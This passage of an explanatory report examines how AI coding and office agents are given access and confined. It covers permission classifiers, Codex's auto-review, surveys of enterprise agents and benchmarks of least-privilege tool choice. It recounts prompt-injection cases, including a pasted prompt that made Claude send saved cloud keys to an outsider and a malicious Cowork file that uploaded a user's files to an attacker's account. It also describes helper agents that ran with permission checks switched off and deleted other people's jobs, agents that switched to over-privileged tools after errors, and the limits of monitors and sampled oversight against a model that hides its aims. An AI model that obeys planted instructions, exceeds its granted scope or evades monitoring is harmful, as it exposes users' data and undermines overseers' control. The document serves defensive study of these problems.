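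The 17% comes from about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By August, auto mode was being compared with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a much easier standard to meet.

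Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages don't give the risk of an average session. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode ones, so the two modes would be almost equally risky. Anthropic did not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. It also advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may include more dangerous work.

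The evidence that auto mode makes people more productive is weaker. Anthropic reported that users of auto mode in its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, the sets of changes programmers submit for merging into shared code. But these users chose the mode, and people with many routine tasks or more enthusiasm for agents might have produced more without it. The figure also doesn't count the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra code.

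Even if the whole gain is real, an agent that does more work has more chances to do harm. In the tester experiment, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, about an eighth of that rate. An agent that runs overnight with only the classifier checking it would do more harm in total than one with an inattentive human reviewer if it attempted more than eight times as many dangerous commands.

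### Limits that nobody has stated

Outside researchers have focused on requests that don't make clear how far the agent may go. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. More than a third of all changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project folder. For example, when the usual clean-up tool wasn't available, the agent edited the project's own records.

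Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to compare the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked for old files from a range of projects to be deleted but did not say that colleagues' files were off limits. The researchers recorded what each agent tried to do, then had its checker judge the same actions again with the missing limits added to the request:

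| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates show how much a checker depends on knowing the limits. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none tried a forbidden action in 384 runs. The rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code had proposed just 24 forbidden ones.

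Sinclair and Smith had found the same difficulty with human employees, but stating the limits took much less work for coding agents. A sentence naming the project and the owner of the files was enough, whereas the retail bank spent two years defining its roles. However, Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from an answer key, and a busy programmer may forget the limit that matters.

### How OpenAI's Codex differs

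OpenAI separates what Codex can technically do from when it must ask permission. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access and must ask before going beyond those limits. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the permission prompts. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the sandbox and has a second agent answer requests to leave it.

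*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found another way after 4 of the refusals, leaving 3 interruptions.

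This is closer to least privilege than auto mode is without a sandbox, because about 93% of the actions happened inside a fixed boundary that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Users of Claude Code can add a sandbox too, but auto mode doesn't require one. In both products, the reviewer doesn't check routine work inside the permitted area, so anything valuable stored there has less protection.

The reviewers also consider how risky an action is, not just whether it was authorised. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible. A human supervisor might also have approved those 16, but a permission system would have refused them.

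Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to compare how well the products resisted prompt injection. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Most of Claude's advantage evidently came from the models, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks bypassed. Auto-review made a clearer difference for Codex, as 19.03% of attacks succeeded with Full Access. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

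### A monitor in place of narrow permissions

Auto mode leaves the agent with most of its user's access and checks how the agent uses it, which is monitoring rather than least privilege. By default, the agent can read a project's stored passwords and send them to the services they belong to. The first time it tries to read a file outside the project, it asks the user, who can allow all such reads from then on.

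A monitor has advantages over a list of permissions. Nobody has to predict which commands a repair will require, and the limits change with each request. The monitor isn't affected by fatigue and can stop an action before any harm occurs, whereas hospitals mostly checked their logs afterwards, if at all. It can also distinguish between two uses of the same permission, such as a routine upload of code to a team's private store and an upload of the same code to a public site, which may be a leak.

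The protection is only probable, however. If an agent makes four separate overreaching attempts and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83^4 ≈ 53%.

An agent can't use a permission it lacks, however often it tries. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode's classifier was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent tests. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the package's tests, using a download tool that steals data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch this, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

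Trębacz and colleagues warned that Auto-review can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. These monitors also offer little protection against a user who asks for something improper. When *Ajar* (2026) put its test instructions in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action presented. Since August, though, Anthropic has listed some actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should refuse even on request.

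Limits stated in conversation are less dependable than fixed rules. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload anything, the classifier blocks uploads as long as that message remains in the conversation, but the software may drop the message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic therefore advises users who want a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

A monitor could also make least privilege easier to apply. Just-in-time access is burdensome mainly because a person has to answer each request, and an automatic reviewer takes seconds. Claude Code already works this way for network access when its sandbox is on. Commands start with no connection, the agent names the sites a command needs, and if the classifier approves, only that command can reach them. A wrong approval exposes only the named sites.

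## Company agents that run on employees' permissions

Claude Code usually runs under a programmer's account, and companies give other AI agents access to email, customer records and cloud systems in much the same way. An agent with an employee's permissions can start work at once because nobody has to decide what access it needs, but it can also reach everything the employee can. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said its developers were more productive as a result.

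### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's account. The employee signs in, and the agent receives a token, a string of characters that the company's systems accept as proof of the employee's permission. A token can carry limits, such as read-only access to a calendar, but someone has to choose them. An agent on a programmer's computer may not need a token, since it can use the passwords and keys already saved there.

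A team can also run its agents on a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The team sets up the account once and gives every agent the same key, so the account must have every permission that any agent needs. Suppose ten agents each need 12 permissions, 4 shared by all ten and 8 that no other agent needs. The account must then have 4 + 10 × 8 = 84 permissions, so every agent holds seven times as many as it needs.

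The slowest way is to give each agent an identity of its own, with a named owner and permissions chosen for its work.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name is in the log | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's account | What the employee can reach, unless the token is limited | The employee's | Cancel the token or the employee's session |
| Shared service account | What any agent on the account needs | The shared account's | Change the key, which stops all the agents |
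| Own identity | What someone has granted to this agent | The agent's | Disable this agent |

An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. In advice from July 2026, Microsoft described a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves looking at things. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants it broader access than intended, and moves on. Other teams make an agent an owner or administrator to get a pilot working and never reduce its permissions.

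A shared account can also let people do things through the agent that their own permissions don't allow. Suppose a personnel assistant runs on an account that can read every salary, and an employee who can't open the salary file asks it what a colleague earns. If the agent checks only its own permissions, it will answer. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on agents' access and concluded that a valid credential is not enough to show that an action is authorised. The person who made the request, the agent that chose the action and the account used to carry it out may all have different rights.

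A company can avoid the problem by requiring that both the agent's role and the employee's permissions allow each action. If the employee can open 10,000 files, the agent's role covers 2,000, and 500 files are in both sets, the agent can open only those 500 for that employee. This doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight on a schedule, because there is no requesting employee whose permissions can be checked.

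### Files that employees could open but never found

The unused permissions in Oso's data on office workers probably did less harm than they could have, because people rarely come across files they aren't looking for. An agent that searches everything its user can open removes that accidental protection.

Suppose a manager saves a list of planned redundancies in a folder that, by mistake, all 5,000 employees can open. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across the list in a year, the expected number of readers is 0.5. The company then gives everyone an agent that searches all the files they can open. If 2% of employees ask it about their department's future and the search finds the list each time, 100 people will read it. No permission has changed, and none of the 100 meant to snoop. Limiting the search to files employees can open doesn't prevent this, because they can all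 open the list.

Access to several systems adds to the risk. Microsoft gave the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. The agent can combine what it finds in ways that nobody approved, even though each connection may look harmless by itself. Banks have a similar problem with employees whose old and new permissions are dangerous only in combination. Surapani and colleagues listed limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

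An agent with wider access reads more files and messages, so it is more likely to come across instructions planted by outsiders, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic's staff ran into a similar risk after a security test, when they posted the test's malicious prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. According to Anthropic, staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

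These agents are also useful largely because they can search across many systems. An employee who asks why a customer cancelled may need an email, a support ticket and an invoice from three departments, and could not have named any of them beforehand. The 9/11 Commission made the same argument for letting analysts search other agencies' intelligence. The catalogue that the WMD Commission proposed for the most sensitive files could work here too. The agent would search short descriptions and ask the file's owner before opening anything restricted.

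Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, instead has the user choose a folder. The agent runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can see only that folder and a settings folder. The user can allow it to read files, to change but not delete them, or to change and delete them. This is useful for tidying a set of reports but much less useful for answering the question about the customer, unless the user connects the agent to other systems, which widens its access again.

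### What surveys of companies report

*Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports on research by Cequence, which sells security software, and Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm. It found that 33% of agents had least-privilege access, while the rest relied on broader standing permissions that companies reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

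If both figures are shares of respondents, at least 61% were confident about agents they had described as having broader access. But the first figure may be a share of agents, in which case a few companies with very many agents could account for much of the gap. Alger's article doesn't report the number of respondents or how the researchers chose them.

Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, thought the confidence came from having a policy and an approval process, which work only if whoever creates the agent gets its permissions right. He said companies constantly overlook agents that inherited their creator's permissions.

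The survey also asked about incidents and controls:

- 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended role. In 29% this had a measurable effect on the business, and another 36% caught it just beforehand.
- 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempted an action.
- 32% could automatically detect and isolate an agent acting out of scope within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.
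- 14% let agents connect to outside tools and data without restriction.

Cequence benefits if companies find these figures alarming, and "outside its intended role" could cover anything from an unwanted email to a deleted database. Alger also quoted an executive at AvePoint, another software vendor, who said that 88% of organisations had suffered an AI-related breach in the past year, but that could include many breaches unrelated to an agent's permissions.

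Academic evidence is more independent but measures different things. Surapani and colleagues cited a study that counted 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which took actions. They cited another study that found the programs connecting agents to tools often run with broad access to their host computer. From their own review, they concluded that few documented deployments could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. This supports the view that broad access is common, though companies that document their systems may not be typical.

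### Stolen keys, an approved website and deleted jobs

In February 2026 an Anthropic security researcher tested whether an employee could be tricked into misusing Claude Code. The researcher emailed the employee a seemingly ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste. Most of the prompt described routine set-up work, but one step was for Claude to read the employee's saved keys for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the researchers repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

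Anthropic wrote that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. The instruction came from the user, so a monitor for actions the user didn't request had nothing to detect. Only fixed limits would have worked, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the keys where the agent couldn't read them. A programmer who wants Claude to deploy software to Amazon's cloud needs to give it a key, but that key could be temporary and work only for that deployment.

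The second case involved much narrower permissions. Cowork could read the user's chosen folder and contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product can't work without. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The software that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to an approved address.

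Anthropic had treated the addresses on its list as safe, but an agent allowed to contact an address can use everything that address offers, including file uploads. The company added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The agent can still reach the same address and do all its legitimate work, which is unusual for a restriction on access.

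*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security parts of the company's report of the same name, describes the third case, a real accident on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started helper agents with permission checks switched off, and one helper deleted many jobs. Anthropic neither logged the employee's use of AI nor monitored it automatically, so the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

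Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. An agent with its own identity could have been limited to deleting jobs it had started. Other people's jobs would then have been safe, whatever the agent intended. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping permission checks. At the time of the risk report, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

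### Why Anthropic accepts broad access

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows with each new ability and permission. The company also considers the benefits lost by not using agents, which grow as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team.

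The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on figures that Anthropic hasn't given. Suppose a new model is half as likely to fail as the old one, but its wider access makes a failure five times as damaging. The expected loss rises to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times what it was. Wider access is worth granting only if the extra work is worth more than the extra expected loss, and a company that hasn't had a major failure can easily underestimate that loss.

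Anthropic has narrowed access where it considers a loss most serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security campaign that began in early April, partly because internal use of agents had outgrown "traditional access and monitoring approaches". The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Access to the weights requires approval from two parties, and privileged cloud accounts require reauthentication every hour.

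The campaign took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. If each engineer spent ten weeks on the campaign, the total would have been about 29 person-years. The campaign also covered reliability and privacy, so narrowing permissions would have taken at most that much of the product engineers' time. Anthropic did not report how many accounts had standing access before or after the campaign. The NSA's experience suggests that a reduction in standing access may not last unless someone also controls new grants.

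For much of its other internal use, Anthropic relies on checking agents' work afterwards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one model read everything that agents wrote in common set-ups that used extended reasoning, but not the instructions they had received. A newer model that saw both checked a quarter of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents. For other internal traffic in which a model used tools, it checked only 0.2%. If an agent took 100 harmful actions in that traffic, and the system sampled each one independently, the chance that the newer model would examine even one of them is

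1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%.

At the 25% rate, the monitoring would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten harmful actions. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

### METR's review and the reliance on limited ability

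The strongest outside check on this reasoning came from METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI models. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

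Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. It also lists as a limitation that the models may be better at this than Anthropic believes. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with models that had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet.

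Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither.

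If agents with broad access are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, companies should reconsider that access whenever they switch to a more capable model. They can easily miss this because an agent's account, token and roles usually stay the same when the company replaces its model, much as bank employees keep their old permissions when they move to a new job. The new model then has access that someone approved for a weaker one.

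METR was assessing catastrophic harm, so its conclusion has little bearing on ordinary accidents. A mistake was enough for the agent to delete the jobs on Anthropic's cluster, because it had permission to delete them.

### Official advice and who follows it

Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a human owner and a written purpose. The identity should be permanent, but access for anything beyond routine work should be granted only when the agent needs it. For example, an agent that handles support tickets would normally only be able to read them. It would receive a second role when it had to change a ticket, and would need separate approval to delete records. Every system the agent uses should check the agent's permissions again rather than rely on the program that coordinates the work. Microsoft also advises companies to review the agent's access regularly, require new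 approval when its work changes materially, and practise shutting it down.

Defining each agent's roles takes more work than lending it an employee's account. At four hours per agent, a company with 500 agents would need 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one person's work, before any reviews. Microsoft sells identity management software, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, though most of its recommendations apply to any supplier's products.

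The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are more cautious. They warn against broad access and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent, since that may be safer. The experience with Claude Code suggests that human approval will provide little protection unless the requests are rare and easy to understand.

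NIST's February 2026 draft on agents' identity and authorisation received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In the meantime, NIST advises companies to build on existing identity standards, because identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades.

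There is little evidence that companies follow this advice. The Cequence survey, which relies on self-reports, suggests that about a third do so in part. Anthropic refers readers to the six agencies' guidance in an article that also describes giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is hard to reconcile with using agents only for low-risk tasks.

Cowork follows the advice more closely. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and each session receives a limited token that the company can cancel without affecting the user's own access. But Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mixture.

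## Experiments that confine AI agents to the task

Companies often let an agent use an employee's permissions because working out narrower ones takes time. Researchers have been testing whether software can work out the narrower permissions, and how many tasks agents fail to finish under them. They have also tested whether agents with more access than a task requires limit themselves to what they need.

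### Which tools agents choose

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are standard tools with modest permissions, and three have broader access or skip safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database, which does neither.

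The standard tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts an agent as overreaching if it uses a broader tool before trying all three standard ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 33.3% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B from the same company. It was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

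Errors made overreach much more common. GPT-5.2 began with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a broader tool after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In a later test on the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B used a broader tool in 8.1% of scenarios when nothing failed and in 56.6% when the first call to each standard tool failed.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the benchmark's reviewers discarded cases in which it was unclear which tools had less privilege. Real choices can be harder than the cases they kept. For example, a tool that reads a whole mailbox and a tool that sends a single message carry different risks, and neither is plainly the lesser permission.

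### Instructions, training and visible privilege

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool that will work and to retry a failed tool before switching to another. Yang, Bu and colleagues found that this instruction reduced overreach, but that the effect weakened as errors accumulated.

Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing the permitted tool with less access, and training models to do the first did not reliably reduce overreach. One training method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of overreach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

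Training models to follow least privilege worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choices and then rewarded them for finishing tasks with standard tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use hardly changed.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports an even larger effect. On kinds of task absent from training, the untrained model acted safely in 689 of 1,020 runs and the trained model in all 1,020, although both had received the same instruction to use least privilege. But the researchers trained the model three times and ran this test only on the best version. On a smaller set of tasks, that version scored almost 98%, while the other two scored about 86%.

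In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a note to each tool's description giving the type of permission (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The eight models they tested could ignore the notes.

The notes reduced overreach by up to 19.3 percentage points, while similar notes about response times did not reduce it for any model. However, many agents now tried each standard tool once and then used a broader one anyway. The benchmark doesn't count that as overreach, although every standard tool would have worked on a second attempt. The share of scenarios that agents completed without any broader tool is therefore a better measure:

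| Model | No help | Privilege notes | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude scored low for a different reason than the other models. It rarely used a broader tool, but it usually tried each standard tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report the problem. The instruction helped partly because it included a direction to retry. Least privilege requires only a second attempt in this benchmark, yet most of the models either used the broader tool or gave up.

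### From a request to a set of permissions

Instructions and training change what an agent tends to do. Other systems set limits that hold even if an attacker controls the agent. Suppose an agent can read a user's email and make bank payments, and the user asks it to pay the October invoice from Harbour Print, a supplier. The invoice is for $1,840, but another email contains a planted instruction to send $9,500 to a different account.

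Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, described a system that could handle this request in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any email, a language model reads the request and the list of tools and writes a set of rules. At first, these might allow only a search for emails from Harbour Print.
2. The agent finds the invoice. The model then proposes a rule that allows a payment of $1,840 to the account shown on it.
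3. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically. The payment rule adds a permission, so it requires approval.
4. Ordinary software checks every action against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. It blocks the $9,500 payment and tells the agent why, so the agent can carry on with the real task.

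The planted email might trick the model into proposing a second payment rule, but the user would have to approve that rule too. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of rule changes added permissions, so a user would see few approval requests. That matters because users of coding agents approved nearly every prompt when they got many.

The approver still has to know which account is right. The invoice also arrived by email, so an attacker could have forged it. If so, an approver who checks only that the payment matches the invoice will approve a payment to the attacker.

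Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, described a Google system that could build the comparison into its policy. A model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, as a permitted sequence of actions in which later steps can depend on earlier results. Here the policy could require the agent to look up the supplier's saved bank details, read the invoice, and make one payment of the invoiced amount to the saved account, so a forged account number would fail the check.

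Emails can supply values for Sapien's checks but can't change the checks. Some requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", leave part of the task to another source. For these, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it only after the agent has fetched that source. Sapien returns blocked actions to the agent instead of asking the user for permission.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) proposed hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them. Someone first labels every tool with its risk, the information it requires and what it produces. Software then works out a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next ones. The tool for transferring money stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded that the payment is confirmed, and an email can't create that record. If no trusted step can supply the confirmation,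 the system stops and asks for help.

In another design, CaMeL, the agent writes a short program for the whole task. Christodorescu and colleagues explained that software can then check what the program would do and where its data would go, before or while it runs. This check requires tools with clear meanings, such as "send payment". According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL also requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well the agent completes tasks.

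With any of these systems, a person may still need to confirm a supplier who has no saved bank details. Suppose a company pays 40 invoices a month, 5 of them to new suppliers, and each confirmation takes two minutes. Confirming only the new suppliers takes 10 minutes a month, while confirming all 40 payments would take 80. The person is also more likely to check the shorter list carefully.

### What the limits cost in completed tasks

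Most tests of these systems used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests similar attacks in ten other settings, and Toolathlon consists of longer, multi-step tasks. Iyer and Babu built their own benchmark, RiskGate.

| System and benchmark | Attack success without limits | Attack success with limits | Effect on users' tasks |
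|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About as many completed |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About as many completed |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | Not measured this way | 5–7% still possible | Within a few percent |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | Not measured this way | 15–38% still possible | Within a few percent |
| Risk-aware gating, RiskGate | 100% | 0% | All completed either way |

The systems in the table faced different tests, so the table isn't a ranking. Shi and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and counted an attack as possible if the rules left any way to carry it out. This standard is much harder to meet and doesn't depend on how well the model resists being tricked.

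Progent's 1.0% attack success rate came from a setting that automatically approved every added permission, to imitate a careless user. With a careful human reviewer, no attacks succeeded. The researchers also allowed harmless-looking read tools in every AgentDojo task. The results are therefore better evidence that software can limit an agent's actions than that it can limit what the agent reads.

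The perfect score for risk-aware gating calls for caution because the 100% attack rate came from a simulated agent that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. Iyer and Babu also used seven real models to compare their system with a simpler one that showed only the next useful tools, regardless of risk. Attacks led to a dangerous action in 25% of trials with the simpler system and in none with theirs. The added steps increased the amount of text the models processed by about 17%.

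Iyer and Babu designed both the tasks and the tool labels, so the labels fitted the tasks unusually well. When they set the system's penalty for risk too low, half the tasks that required an approved action failed. The protection also failed if an attacker could forge a confirmation. Even without forgery, some of the benchmark's confirmations seem weak. For example, opening an email can count as approval to delete it, although they specified that approval must not come from the email's own text.

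Other tests showed more clearly that confinement can block legitimate work. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that blocked 523 of 588 attack goals in AgentDojo, but also wrongly refused at least one necessary action in 6 of 97 user tasks, or about 6%. The researchers replayed the correct actions without running an agent. An agent might have found another way to finish some of those six tasks, or failed others for reasons unrelated to the gateway.

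*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a case much like the Harbour Print invoice. A strict list of permitted payments cut task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The list didn't prevent any attacks, since both models had already resisted every planted instruction without it. But the test covered only 20 combinations of task and attack for each setting, all with one familiar style of attack. It provides little evidence about attacks designed for newer models, or about agents that overreach when nobody is attacking them.

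Limits work worst when the attack uses the same type of action as the user's request, as it did in 14 of the 18 remaining failures in *Bounded Agents* (2026). An agent that has to make a payment needs a payment tool, and a rule that allows any payment also allows the attacker's. The rule also has to specify the payee and the amount, as Sapien's rules can.

### Why agents may be easier to confine than people

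Companies gave employees permissions by role because nobody could adjust them for every task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argued that an agent is "more governable than a human employee" in this respect. Its task arrives as text, so software can read it and issue the necessary permissions in well under a second.

Noyan tested the idea on a synthetic dataset of office tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. The baseline agent held all 15 permissions for every task. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and measured how much of the total each method removed. Limiting agents by department removed 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's permissions raised this to 84.4%. The model took about 14 minutes to train on one inexpensive processor.

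The gap supports the opening section's argument that generalists need limits for each task. But the 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks required. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version met both that limit and the required precision. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

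Even with this error rate, software could make least privilege much cheaper. In the opening section's customer database example, asking for access each time wasted $10,000 per worker per year. If software correctly answered 77% of the requests at almost no cost, and a person handled the rest, the delays would cost about $2,300. The company could then refuse standing access in many cases where doing so was previously too expensive.

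Temporary permissions also prevent the build-up seen at banks and the NSA. Suppose a company starts 1,000 agent tasks a day, and each task receives 5 permissions for 15 minutes. A quarter of an hour is 1/96 of a day, so the average number of permissions in force is

1,000 × 5 / 96 ≈ 52.

If each of those permissions lasted until a review 90 days later, 450,000 would eventually be active at once. A company can start a new copy of an agent for each task and shut it down afterwards, which it can't do with employees because they stay in their jobs between tasks.

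A fresh copy of an agent also remembers nothing from earlier tasks. Someone who has read a secret report still knows its contents after losing access, but a company can delete an agent's working memory. This advantage disappears if the agent saves notes for later or leaves data in other systems. Deleting the memory has a drawback too, since the next copy may have to work out again how a project is organised or why an earlier repair failed.

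Agents may also be better suited to the risk tokens that the JASON scientists proposed for intelligence analysts. An employee would tire of comparing the price of every document, but an agent can consider a price before each action and has no personal reason to hoard tokens. However, the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the software has to enforce the budget.

### Tasks whose limits are hard to write

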